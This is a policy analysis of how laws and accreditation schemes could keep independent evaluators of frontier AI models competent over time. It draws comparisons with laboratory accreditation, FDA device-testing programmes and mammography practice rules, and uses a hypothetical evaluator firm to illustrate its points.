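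Read literally, the second part covers whom the auditor has employed in the past, so a firm whose experts all left last year could still claim the experience, although the general competence requirement might rule it out. The law also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but very few exist for frontier AI. The developer picks the auditor, and the audit provisions create no register of approved firms or procedure for removing a bad one. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to have the required audit done. The Attorney General might also argue that an audit by an incompetent firm doesn't count, but that would be a slow and uncertain way to keep auditors up to date.

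The yearly audit cycle helps a little, because an auditor must meet the competence requirement each time a developer hires one. Each report must also describe the auditor's methods and list the people involved. Readers could compare reports from different years to see whether the methods had changed along with the models, unless the developer had redacted those parts.

New York's bill would start much like the Illinois law and add accreditation later. Under the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a large developer could choose its own verifier until the end of 2028, so long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029, it could use only a state-accredited verifier. The verifier's staff would need expertise in corporate compliance and in the technical safety of frontier models.

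The responsible state office would have until July 2028 to write the accreditation rules, including when and how it could revoke an accreditation. It would then review the rules every year and, where necessary, update them for changes in the market for verifiers, gaps in verification, and new scientific understanding of catastrophic risk. This schedule is firmer than California's, which requires review "regularly". But as in California, the office could raise the standard for new applicants without re-examining verifiers already accredited. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 29 July 2026, and it went to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology.

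Auditors in Illinois and verifiers in New York would mainly check whether a developer had complied with existing commitments or legal requirements. A federal IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The FRONTIER Act provides for both kinds of work. It would also require annual compliance audits for a larger group of developers. Those auditors would need no licence, but they would have to meet a competence requirement copied almost word for word from Illinois.

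Skill in compliance auditing probably lasts longer. A good auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, and whether the right managers saw the results, without knowing much about the latest model. But if the company promised to elicit a model's full abilities before release, the auditor needs someone who knows what good elicitation currently involves to judge whether it complied.

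### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would not need a licence.

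A register identifies evaluators to the government. Unless officials judge an evaluator's competence before adding it, they have no earlier assessment to revisit when its methods become outdated. Anthropic seemed more open to such a judgement in June, when it published a policy framework recommending that the government explore a licensing system, publish standards for evaluators and fund new evaluators. A company spokesperson said the draft bill represented the framework's proposals.

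Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That criticism covers the whole bill, including the government's power to block a dangerous model, but the gap is also wide on keeping evaluators competent. After the backlash, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft, though the wording it singled out concerns the bill's effect on state laws.

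### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) has the most developed rules for evaluators after designation. Its designated evaluators, called notified bodies, assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric systems and AI built into medical devices. Frontier models fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI, which give notified bodies no role.

Article 31 makes competence a continuing requirement. A notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff available with experience of the relevant types of AI systems. If it uses subcontractors, it must have enough expertise of its own to evaluate their work. It must also keep up with the relevant technical standards.

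Under Article 36, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think a body no longer meets these requirements must investigate without delay. If it confirms the problem, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. An authority could therefore respond to a loss of skill in one area by restricting the designation instead of withdrawing it. The FRONTIER Act's list of grounds for revocation doesn't include that option.

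Article 37 lets the European Commission step in if a national authority is too lenient. The Commission investigates when there is reason to doubt a body's competence, and can ask the member state to take corrective measures. If the state doesn't act, the Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation. No current US law or bill gives a second authority this kind of power over an evaluator.

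The Act itself sets no expiry date for a designation and no minimum number of assessments. National authorities must monitor the bodies they designate. If a body relied on accreditation to gain its designation, its accreditor will also check it periodically.

The rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act originally scheduled its main duties for high-risk systems for August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties to give developers more time to prepare, to December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A body designated early could therefore wait years for much of its compulsory work and fall out of practice.

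The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the closest EU equivalent to a designation rule for frontier models. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to use qualified independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

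To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the specific risk, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential business information. Because the expertise must match the risk, a firm couldn't use its reputation for hacking tests to qualify as a biology evaluator. But the developer decides whether an evaluator qualifies, and no public body grants a status that it could later revoke. The code also sets no limit on how old the experience may be.

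### Is it too early to accredit AI evaluators?

The UK government's September 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* covers AI assurance, the broad work of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and work as intended. The government preferred to start by certifying individual professionals. It considered accrediting firms premature because an accreditor needs standards to apply, and those for AI assurance were still immature.

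Other work supports the government's view of the field. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), which draws on interviews about turning AI assurance into a profession, describes an emerging field with unsettled practices. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure is still notoriously difficult. If an authority accredited firms anyway, it might end up judging their paperwork, and a firm could then advertise its official status while using tests that provide little information.

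Certifying individuals first would let clients see which firms have the skilled testers as people change employers. But frontier evaluation also relies heavily on an organisation's resources, such as its harnesses, unpublished tasks and computing budget. A certified expert at a firm with a poor harness may still produce a misleading score. Individual certificates would also need renewal, because they can go out of date.

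Industry groups in California have used the lack of standards to oppose compulsory audits. In a letter against a related bill, AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who work to clear standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection inferred that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may perform them. Firms have little reason to seek a credential for work that nobody has to buy, so an auditing profession could take a very long time to form if audits stay voluntary.

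Brundage and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper on frontier auditing, propose tiered accreditation. This answers part of the British objection, because an authority wouldn't have to decide whether the whole field was ready. It could accredit firms for lighter audits now and withhold approval for more demanding work until the methods improved. However, a firm could still meet its tier's standard when it applied and fall below it within a year.

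Illinois developers will have to hire auditors from January 2028, even if accreditation is postponed and no one has worked out how to tell whether an auditor is competent.

### Where an evaluator could decline unnoticed

No current law, bill or code described here requires an evaluator to do a minimum amount of work or take a proficiency test.

Larkfield's inactive biology team would probably go unnoticed under most of these systems. In California, Larkfield's annual report would show no departures, because the biologists still work for the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield would have to file regular reports only if a very large developer had retained it. An EU authority would have to investigate once it had sufficient reason to doubt the team, but an inactive team would produce few results that could raise such doubts.

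The FRONTIER Act would deal better with Larkfield's network team, whose method suits a single model working for a few hours. The firm's plan would have to explain how it would adapt to systems with hundreds of agents, and the firm would have to follow that plan to keep its licence. In Illinois, the developer would have to notice the problem when choosing an auditor.

In the table, "none" means that the provisions on evaluators contain no such rule, though a regulator might be able to add one.

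| Law, bill or code | Entry test | Term | Re-testing | Minimum activity | Obsolete methods | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Attorney General assesses plan, staff and independence | 3 years | New application after expiry | None | Express ground for revocation | Optional, on five grounds |
| California SB 813, as signed | State agency's criteria, due by January 2028 | None | None, but an annual report | None | No express ground; regular review of criteria | Agency must write procedures that consider competence |
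| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary finds every element of the plan adequate | None | None on a schedule; ad hoc assessments can reproduce findings | None | Express ground, plus a plan for keeping methods current | Mandatory after certain findings |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence"; developer chooses | None; annual audit | Developer must hire a competent auditor each year | None | None | No licence to revoke |
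| New York A. 11636 (bill) | State accreditation, compulsory from 2029 | None | None | None | Annual review of the rules | Left to regulations |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registration, no licence | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No licence to revoke |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Article 31 requirements | None | Monitoring by national authority | None | No express ground; competence is a continuing duty | Authority restricts, suspends or withdraws |
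| EU Code of Practice | Expertise in the risk, evaluation experience, security | None | Developer judges when choosing an evaluator | None | None | No designation to revoke |

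## How is a body's scope of competence defined, and what happens when technology moves outside it?

Larkfield's network team stayed on the official register because the wording of its scope still seemed to cover its work. The way an accreditor writes a scope determines whether it exposes a problem like this.

### Fixed scopes

Accreditors have traditionally written fixed scopes, which list the particular tests a body may perform and the methods it may use. They commonly refer to G18, a guideline that ILAC last revised in January 2024. According to *How to Create a Scope of Accreditation for ISO/IEC 17025 Laboratories*, a guide by the consultancy ISOBudgets, a scope under G18 should list the tests or types of test, the materials or products tested and, where appropriate, the methods. The kettle laboratory's entry might read "leakage current, household kettles", followed by the number and edition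 of the standard that describes the measurement.

To add an entry, the laboratory applies for an extension and the accreditor assesses the new work. This is slow, but anyone who reads the list can see exactly what the accreditor has checked.

The European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), an association of national accreditors, describes the drawbacks in EA-2/15 (EA, 2023). A laboratory can't add a closely related test without another assessment, even if it has already shown competence in the general area, and it may miss a customer's deadline while it waits. EA also distinguishes between carrying out specific listed tests and applying one's knowledge to new ones. An evaluator of frontier models constantly needs to apply its knowledge to new tests.

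### Flexible scopes

Under a flexible scope, a laboratory may add or modify methods within limits the accreditor sets, without a new assessment each time. Before granting a flexible scope, the accreditor must assess how the laboratory develops and checks new methods, as well as how it performs existing ones.

Suppose a food laboratory has a flexible scope for measuring pesticides in fruit with one chemical technique, and a customer asks about a pesticide it has never measured. Under EA-2/15, the laboratory first checks that the request falls within the limits of its scope. It tells the customer that it can't issue an accredited report yet, and explains the delay and cost. It makes sure it has the equipment and qualified staff, then develops the method and tests whether it works. It may add the pesticide to its list of accredited activities only after the method passes, and it must normally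 show that list to anyone who asks. If the method doesn't work, the laboratory has to find out why. It may need to revise the method, or narrow the limits of its scope and inform the accreditor.

Accreditors don't have to offer flexible scopes. Those that do must consider how much freedom the laboratory wants, how good its controls are and how stable its technical staff is. They must also look at real cases of the laboratory using its process. The laboratory can never use the flexibility to move outside the agreed limits, and the accreditor can later reduce or withdraw it.

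EA advises accreditors to consider their own familiarity with the work too, because in emerging fields "the competency requirements may not yet be fully known". Frontier AI evaluation is such a field. A small evaluator that depends on two or three specialists might also have trouble showing that its staff is stable.

### Checking a new method

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, requires a laboratory that adopts a published standard method to verify that it can perform the method properly, for example by getting accurate results on samples with known values. The laboratory must validate a method, which means showing that it is fit for its purpose, if it designed the method itself, modified a standard one, or wants to use a standard one outside its intended range.

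To validate a method, a laboratory:

1. specifies what the method has to achieve, such as the smallest amount of a pesticide it must detect;
2. measures the method's performance, including its accuracy and the range over which it works;
3. compares the performance with the requirements and states whether the method is fit for its intended use;
4. keeps records of the procedure, the requirements, the results and the final statement.

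The standard suggests several ways of measuring performance. The laboratory can test a reference material of known value, or change conditions such as temperature to see whether the results stay consistent. It can also compare its results with those of another validated method or another laboratory. If the laboratory changes the method, it must check the effect of the change and repeat the validation if the original is no longer valid.

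An AI evaluator could do much of this. If Larkfield built a new harness for teams of agents, it could try the harness on an older model that other evaluators had already tested thoroughly. It could vary the token budget, the number of agents and the wording of the instructions, and ask another evaluator to test the same model independently. METR did something similar when it changed software frameworks.

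However, Larkfield would have no good equivalent of a reference material. A chemist can buy a sample containing a known amount of lead, but nobody can supply a frontier model whose maximum ability is known. The best score recorded for an older model is only a lower limit on its ability, because a better harness might beat it. Larkfield could discover that its harness was worse than a competitor's, but could never prove that the harness elicited everything the model could do.

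### Why calibration laboratories have a stated range

A calibration laboratory checks a customer's instrument against a more accurate reference. Its scope typically lists the quantity it measures, the range it can cover, and the uncertainty of its results. For example, an accreditor might find a laboratory competent to calibrate thermometers from −20 to 150 °C with an uncertainty of 0.05 °C.

The range is there because the laboratory has evidence of accuracy only at temperatures where it has reliable references. A thermometer that is accurate at 150 °C may be far off at 400 °C, and the laboratory's heating equipment might not get that hot. Customers use the uncertainty to judge whether the result will be precise enough for them. A factory that has to control a process to within 0.01 degrees would get little use from this laboratory's calibrations, even though the laboratory is competent within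 its scope.

AI evaluators sometimes publish similar information already. METR's 16-hour limit on reliable measurements was effectively the top of its range, and its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was a statement of uncertainty. METR published both voluntarily, but an accreditor could write the range and the uncertainty into a scope and require evidence for them.

### Codes for medical devices

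The European Union limits each notified body to assessing certain types of device and technology. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2185* (2017) lists the codes that bodies use when they apply for designation and that member states use to announce each body's designated scope.

Some codes describe a device's purpose. MDA 0101, for example, covers powered implants that stimulate, inhibit or monitor bodily functions, such as pacemakers. Other codes describe features that many types of device share, such as sterility, nanomaterials or control by software. A third group covers manufacturing technologies, including metal processing and biotechnology. Assessing a pacemaker could therefore require competence under several codes, and a body with excellent heart specialists might still lack the expertise to judge whether the device was sterile.

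The system is much less precise about software. Standalone medical device software has a single code, MDA 0315. A body that has assessed only simple dose calculators could hold the same code as one that specialises in AI for detecting tumours, because the list has no code for AI. The authority might ask about AI expertise before it designates a body, but a manufacturer couldn't tell from the code whether the body has that expertise.

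Catch-all codes have a similar weakness. MDA 0318 covers "other active non-implantable devices", so a new kind of device could fall within a body's scope before anyone had checked whether the body understood it. An AI authority that used "other risks from frontier models" as a category would have the same problem.

The separate list for tests on blood and other samples includes codes for the knowledge an assessor needs, such as microscopy or chromatography. An AI authority could usefully do the same, with codes for fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen data) or for running large teams of agents. It could then add a code when evaluation began to require a new skill, without redefining every risk.

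### What happens when a standard is revised

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ties scope to specific editions of technical standards. Its voluntary Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) covers laboratories that test medical devices. A laboratory gets accreditation from an FDA-recognised accreditor, then applies to the FDA. The FDA generally accepts results from these laboratories without asking for more information about the testing methods.

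*The Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Program* (2024), an FDA draft guidance document, includes a sample scope that lists each edition of a standard on its own line with its own identifying number. The sample also names any clauses that the accreditation doesn't cover. A laboratory may label a test as part of ASCA only if the standard and method were within its scope at the time.

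When the FDA recognises a new edition of a standard, it may set a transition period during which manufacturers can still use the old one. After that period, according to FDA's *Testing Laboratories*, the agency withdraws recognition of the old edition and generally stops accepting test reports that rely on it. The draft guidance tells accreditors to remove the old edition from a laboratory's scope at a later assessment. A laboratory can test to the new edition under ASCA only if that edition is in its scope.

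One laboratory's record in FDA's *ASCA-Accredited Testing Laboratories* shows how slowly this can happen. Its entry for the February 2014 edition of IEC 60601-1-2, a standard on electromagnetic interference, became inactive on 17 December 2023, almost ten years after publication. A revision can also split one standard into two, as happened in 2021 to ISO 10993-10, a 2010 standard for testing whether devices irritate or sensitise the skin. In its 2020 guidance, FDA acknowledges that a new edition may also mean changing the extra requirements that ASCA places on laboratories.

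Fifteen laboratories in FDA's ASCA scheme applied to expand their scopes in 2025. The scheme had 102 accredited laboratories at the end of that year. FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025* gives an average of 55 days for the agency to finish its review or ask for more information. This doesn't include the accreditor's assessment, which comes first. At METR's latest doubling rate, the time horizon of frontier models grows by about 40% in 55 days.

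The main advantage of ASCA's approach is that an old method loses its official status on a known date, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that a particular laboratory has become incompetent. An AI authority could do the same by numbering versions of task sets and setting a date after which it would no longer accept results from an old version.

But the committees that write technical standards can take years to produce a new version, while METR's enlarged task set lasted about 14 weeks. An AI authority would probably need a government institute or a group of evaluators to issue new versions much faster. Even then, ASCA's approach would help only with risks that already have a usable test.

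### Training for a new imaging technology

US mammography rules deal with new technology by retraining people. Under eCFR's *Quality standards*, a physician who has never trained in a particular type of mammography, such as film or digital, needs at least 8 hours of training in it before interpreting its images independently.

Similar 8-hour requirements apply to the technologists who take the images and to the medical physicists who survey the equipment. A machine that a facility converts from one modality to another also counts as new under the rules. The facility must evaluate it before using it on patients and follow its accreditor's procedure for accrediting it.

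Physicians need 60 hours of medical education in mammography to qualify initially, so the rule is based on the assumption that most of their knowledge carries over to the new technology. They must also keep up their training in each modality they use and meet separate requirements for how many examinations they read.

An AI authority could add a short training requirement much more easily than re-accredit every evaluator. For instance, it might require testers who had only worked with single agents to train on teams of agents before leading an evaluation of such teams. But attending training for eight hours doesn't prove that someone has learned anything, and training wouldn't give a firm the harness or computing budget it lacked.

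The authority would also have to decide what counted as a new modality. The change from film to digital images was easy to recognise, but AI models improve through many smaller releases. A model that looks like an ordinary upgrade may be the first that can use a budget 10 times larger. If the authority waited until everyone agreed that the technology was new, evaluators might already have tested several models badly.

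### An outdated list or a self-assessed method?

A fixed scope can go out of date in two ways. If the wording is precise, a new model may fall outside it, and the evaluator has to wait for an extension or work without accreditation. This is inconvenient, but at least everyone can see the problem. If the wording is broad, the evaluator can keep working with a method that no longer suits the models, as Larkfield's network team did.

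A flexible scope avoids the wait but makes the evaluator responsible for deciding whether its own method works. ANSI's *Flexible Scope of Accreditation for Laboratories* explains that a laboratory may be able to claim accreditation for a changed method before its accreditor assesses the change. The evaluator has a customer waiting and a financial reason to decide that the method is good enough, and it may also make an honest mistake. The accreditor might not discover the mistake until its next visit, and might miss it then if it doesn't choose that method for inspection.

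EA requires its members to treat reports issued under flexible and fixed scopes as equally reliable. This makes sense for international trade, but a reader can't assume that the accreditor has seen the method behind a particular report. An AI evaluator could publish the date it validated each method and whether the accreditor had reviewed it.

A flexible scope may also be unable to cover some kinds of work at all. In 2015 EPPO, the plant-health organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, recorded European accreditors' views on laboratories that diagnose plant pests. The accreditors considered diagnosing a problem of unknown cause much more complex than testing a plant for a particular pest, and said it depended on expertise. They thought that flexible scopes couldn't cover this kind of diagnosis and that it fell outside ISO/IEC 17025 altogether.

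An evaluator running a hacking test can define success before it starts, much like someone looking for a named pest. An evaluator that examines a model for hidden aims may have to recognise a problem that no one has described before. An accreditor could still check that evaluator's staff, records and past work, but would find it much harder to say in advance which new methods fell within safe limits.

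UKAS, the UK's national accreditor, accepts scopes that are partly fixed and partly flexible. For AI evaluators, I expect the best compromise is to keep the risks and the validated range fixed but allow changes to the harness. Evaluators often have to adjust the harness for each model, and they can compare the old and new versions on the same tasks. The accreditor could also adopt ASCA's requirement that laboratories report, within five calendar days, changes that may affect their participation.

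### A worked scope for an AI evaluator

Suppose an accreditor rewrites the scope of Larkfield's network team to specify the risk domain, the level of access to the model, the type of harness, and the range of task lengths over which Larkfield has validated its methods. When it does, the best models have a time horizon of about two hours.

For the access part, the accreditor could use the levels that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed in January. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it:

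- **AL1** gives black-box access, in which the evaluator can question the model and read its outputs but can't see its internal workings. It includes the model's written reasoning and versions without safety training, along with basic information and at least 20 business days.
- **AL2** adds grey-box access. The evaluator can fine-tune the model on its own data and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. It also gets more detail about the developer's own tests.
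- **AL3** adds white-box access, which includes full access to the model's internal activity. The evaluator also gets the developer's full internal test reports and more than 20 business days.

The levels describe the access a developer provides, but an accreditor could also use them to record what access an evaluator has shown it can use. Fine-tuning access is of little value to a firm that has never fine-tuned a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models as of January, so few firms could have shown competence at AL3.

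Larkfield qualifies at AL1. A developer later asks it to test a model with a 27-hour horizon, which customers will run in teams of hundreds of agents.

| Part of the scope | Larkfield's entry | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Attacks on computer networks | Still within scope |
| Access | AL1 | Probably insufficient |
| Harness | One agent with command-line tools and up to 10 million tokens | Outside scope |
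| Task length | 15 minutes to 8 hours of skilled human work | Outside scope |

The risk domain hasn't changed, so a scope that listed only risks would show no problem. The harness entry no longer fits because Larkfield has never validated a method for teams of agents. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 access may suit minor updates and low-risk models, while AL2 access may suit releases with significant jumps in capability. Larkfield would need to learn new techniques even if the developer offered AL2 immediately.

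The new model would fall outside Larkfield's scope on task length even if customers ran it as a single agent. If the steepness, b, is 1 in the simplified formula for METR's curve, a model with a two-hour horizon would pass about 89% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. Its 50% point, the task length at which it passes half the tasks, is well inside Larkfield's range, so the firm can measure it. With the same b, the new model would pass about 99% of the 15-minute tasks and 77% of the 8-hour tasks, so its 50% point would be longer than any task Larkfield has tested.

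Larkfield could try to extend the curve. Suppose the model passes 23 of its 30 eight-hour tasks. The estimated horizon is then about 26 hours if b is 1, 18 hours if b is 1.5, and 58 hours if b is 0.6. Larkfield could estimate b from its shorter tasks, but it would have to assume that the curve kept the same shape on longer ones. A calibration laboratory would make the same mistake if it certified a thermometer at 400 °C because it had worked well up to 150 °C.

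A smaller improvement might not cause a breach. A model with a five-hour horizon would pass about 38% of the 8-hour tasks, so Larkfield could still measure it if the access and harness remained suitable. The accreditor could therefore let routine releases through and step in when a model passed more than half of the longest tasks.

Task length won't suit every risk. For biology, the accreditor might do better to list the kinds of laboratory procedure on which Larkfield had compared its scores with expert judgements. In either case, Larkfield would have to validate its methods over a wider range before it could report a precise result for the new model. Until then, for the network tests, Larkfield could state in an accredited report only that the model's time horizon, with a single agent and a budget of 10 million tokens, was longer than eight hours.

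## What happens when a designated body stops doing the work?

A body that gets no work can keep its staff, its equipment and its place on the register while it slowly gets worse at its job. How soon an authority should worry depends partly on how fast people lose skills they don't use.

### How fast do unused skills fade?

The best-known analysis of this question is still the one Arthur and colleagues published in 1998. They combined 189 results from 53 articles that tested people after training and again after a period without practice. They expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. If everyone loses one standard deviation, a person who started in the middle of the group falls to the group's original 16th percentile.

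*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) found that people lost almost no skill in the first day without practice. After more than a year, the average loss was between 1.3 and 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a median performer to about the 9th percentile. But that estimate is based on only three results, covering 275 people, and about half of all the results came from gaps of a week or less. Losses were also larger after 8 to 14 days than after 29 to 90 days, probably because different studies used very different tasks.

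Tatel's own analysis draws on 457 sources and covers only skills that involve physical movement, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient. According to the published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), accuracy falls by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month of disuse, and speed by about 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after roughly 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after roughly 13 months. The loss of accuracy varied a lot between studies, and in the dissertation the length of the gap explained only about 14% of that variation.

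AI evaluators mostly read, reason and write code, so these monthly rates don't apply to them directly. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on mental tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75), and much larger losses in accuracy than in speed. But Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory tasks, and there were signs that people retain complex tasks better than simple ones. Judging whether a model's plan for a biology experiment would work is a mental task where accuracy matters, which suggests rapid decay, but it is also a complex, real-world task, which suggests slow decay.

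*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a review of workplace training, may be a closer match. It combined 111 results and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. The loss was larger after gaps of more than a day, but had no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) argues that the basic question still has no definitive answer because of faults in how researchers design and analyse these studies. A regulator can reasonably expect some decline within a year, but the evidence doesn't show whether it should step in after 6 months or after 12.

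These studies also tested individuals, but AI evaluators work in teams. A firm can preserve some of its competence in code, checklists and records of past evaluations, and a colleague who is still in practice may catch a rusty tester's mistakes. This protection fails when the whole team has been idle. Larkfield's two biologists both forgot to ask for a version of the model without safeguards, and nobody else at the firm knew enough to remind them.

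Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had even occasional opportunities to use the skill. People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, as early researchers found when they retrained themselves. In a 1906 experiment, one of them, the psychologist Swift, practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for 11 days. An evaluator that has been idle may therefore need a short period of supervised work rather than a full course of training.

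### Minimum practice in mammography

US mammography has unusually precise rules on staying in practice. The federal standards in the eCFR give each profession its own minimum amount of work for any 24-month period and its own way to requalify after a lapse.

| Role | Minimum in 24 months | To work independently again |
|---|---|---|
| Physician who interprets the images | 960 examinations | 240 supervised examinations, or enough to reach 960, whichever is less |
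| Technologist who takes the images | 200 examinations | 25 supervised examinations |
| Medical physicist who surveys the equipment | 2 facilities and 6 machines | Enough supervised surveys to reach the minimum |

A physician who has read 900 examinations needs only 60 more under supervision, while one who stopped completely needs 240. The physician must do these readings in the six months before returning to independent work. New physicians also need 240 supervised readings, so someone returning after a long absence gets as much supervised practice as a beginner but doesn't have to repeat the initial medical education.

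The minimum applies to the individual physician, but the facility has to keep the records and show them at its annual inspection. This makes a lapse fairly easy to find, because the inspector only has to count and no one has to prove that the physician has made mistakes.

The facilities' inspectors also have to keep up their skills. Imaging Technology News (2018) reports that they need 15 units of continuing education every 36 months, and that new inspectors must work with a mentor before inspecting alone. An accreditor of AI evaluators could also have trouble keeping its assessors' skills current, because with only a few evaluators to assess, they might go a year without seeing a frontier evaluation.

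The rule for medical physicists is the closest to what an AI authority would need, because medical physicists do a small number of large jobs, whereas physicians read hundreds of images. Under this rule, a second survey of the same facility within 10 months doesn't count, nor does a second survey of the same machine within 60 days. Without a similar limit, an AI evaluator could meet a quota by testing one familiar model repeatedly.

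When the FDA proposed its final rules, it acknowledged that no test of continuing competence in reading mammograms existed (Federal Register, 1996). It proposed training and experience requirements anyway. How well counting practice substitutes for measuring skill depends on whether people who practise more are more skilled.

### Does more practice mean better results?

In *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances*, Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested 905 radiologists and breast physicians on sets of 60 cases, 20 of them cancers. They scored overall accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read fewer than 20 cases a week averaged 0.78, and those who read 20 to 50 averaged 0.84. Above that, scores rose only slightly, to 0.87 for people who read more than 200 a week.

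The US minimum is about nine readings a week, so a physician who only just meets it belongs in the group that scored 0.78. The minimum excludes people who have stopped completely, but it's below the volume at which scores level off.

Volume was also a fairly weak guide to any one person's skill. Gandomkar and colleagues tried to predict which readers would score above the median. Their model scored 0.68 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1 when it used only weekly volume and the difficulty of the test set. Adding other characteristics, such as years of experience and hours spent reading, raised the score to 0.78. Practice may not fully explain the difference between busy and less busy readers, because better readers may choose to specialise or attract more work.

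Earlier studies disagreed about whether readers who read more mammograms detect a larger share of cancers. Gandomkar and colleagues list some that found no link, some that found a positive link, and one that found a curved relationship. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, radiologists who didn't routinely read mammograms were less accurate than those who did. But among the routine readers, accuracy didn't differ significantly between those who read more than 5,000 a year and those who read fewer. Readers who received feedback on the cases they had sent for further tests raised fewer false alarms.

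A very high volume of readings may even do harm. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* cites Norwegian data in which radiologists did best at 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year. Above that, they detected a smaller share of cancers, possibly because of fatigue and time pressure.

In the United States, Buist and colleagues found that the radiologists with the lowest volumes raised more false alarms but didn't miss significantly more cancers. The Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute noted that Europe and Canada require 5 to 10 times as many readings as the United States, and that their screening programmes have fewer false alarms and detect cancer at similar rates. Those programmes differ from American ones in other ways, so the higher minimum may not be the reason they have fewer false alarms. In an editorial on the Norwegian study,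 Rosenberg wrote that the effect of reading volume on screening quality was still an open question after decades of work.

Together, the studies give reasonable support for a low minimum that excludes people who hardly ever do the work, but much less support for a high one.

### Too few cases to judge

Even if practice didn't improve anyone's skill, a minimum workload would still be useful, because someone who does very little work produces too few results to judge.

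*Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (Burnside, Lin and colleagues, 2014) calculates how many mammograms a physician must read before an auditor can be 95% confident that the physician detects enough cancers. A physician with a typical detection rate of 4.4 per 1,000 would have to read 2,770. At the US minimum of 480 a year, the same physician would find about two cancers. Finding one more or one fewer could easily happen by chance, and would change the detection rate by half.

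Burnside and colleagues then looked at three years of records for four experienced physicians. Of the 12 yearly results, 5 were clearly adequate and 7 were too uncertain to judge. When they combined each physician's three years of results, all four were clearly adequate. But they point out that the older results may no longer reflect a physician's current skill.

Evaluators of frontier AI are in a much worse position, because even a busy firm might complete only a few evaluations a year in one specialty, and most may find nothing alarming. An authority can't wait three years for more results, because by then the firm will have replaced its tasks and harness several times. The authority could require a minimum number of evaluations to keep evaluators in practice, but it would learn very little about their accuracy from their track records alone.

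### An accreditation programme with almost no inspections

*Medical Devices* (2007), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an FDA programme that accredited many competent organisations and then gave them almost nothing to do.

The law required the FDA to inspect certain domestic medical device factories every two years, but five or six years sometimes passed between visits. In 2002 Congress told the agency to accredit outside organisations that manufacturers could hire to do some of the inspections. The FDA received 23 applications in the first year. Two were incomplete and two failed to show technical competence. The law capped first-year accreditations at 15, so the FDA ranked the other 19 applicants and chose the top 15. One soon withdrew and the FDA later accredited two more, which left 16.

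Between March 2004 and October 2006, those 16 organisations carried out two independent inspections in total. Over the same period, the FDA did up to 277 inspections that manufacturers could have given to an accredited organisation.

One reason was that accreditation alone didn't allow an organisation to start work. Each inspector first had to attend classes and complete three joint inspections with the FDA. Trainees observed the first, led the second with help available, and led the third without help. Manufacturers had to volunteer to host these inspections, and too few did. Some people in the industry thought manufacturers expected a training inspection to be slower, or to be stricter because the trainee and the FDA's inspector would each want to look thorough. The FDA also scheduled inspections at short notice, when some trainees already had other commitments. By October 2006, almost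 three years after the first accreditations, only 7 of the 16 organisations had anyone cleared to inspect alone.

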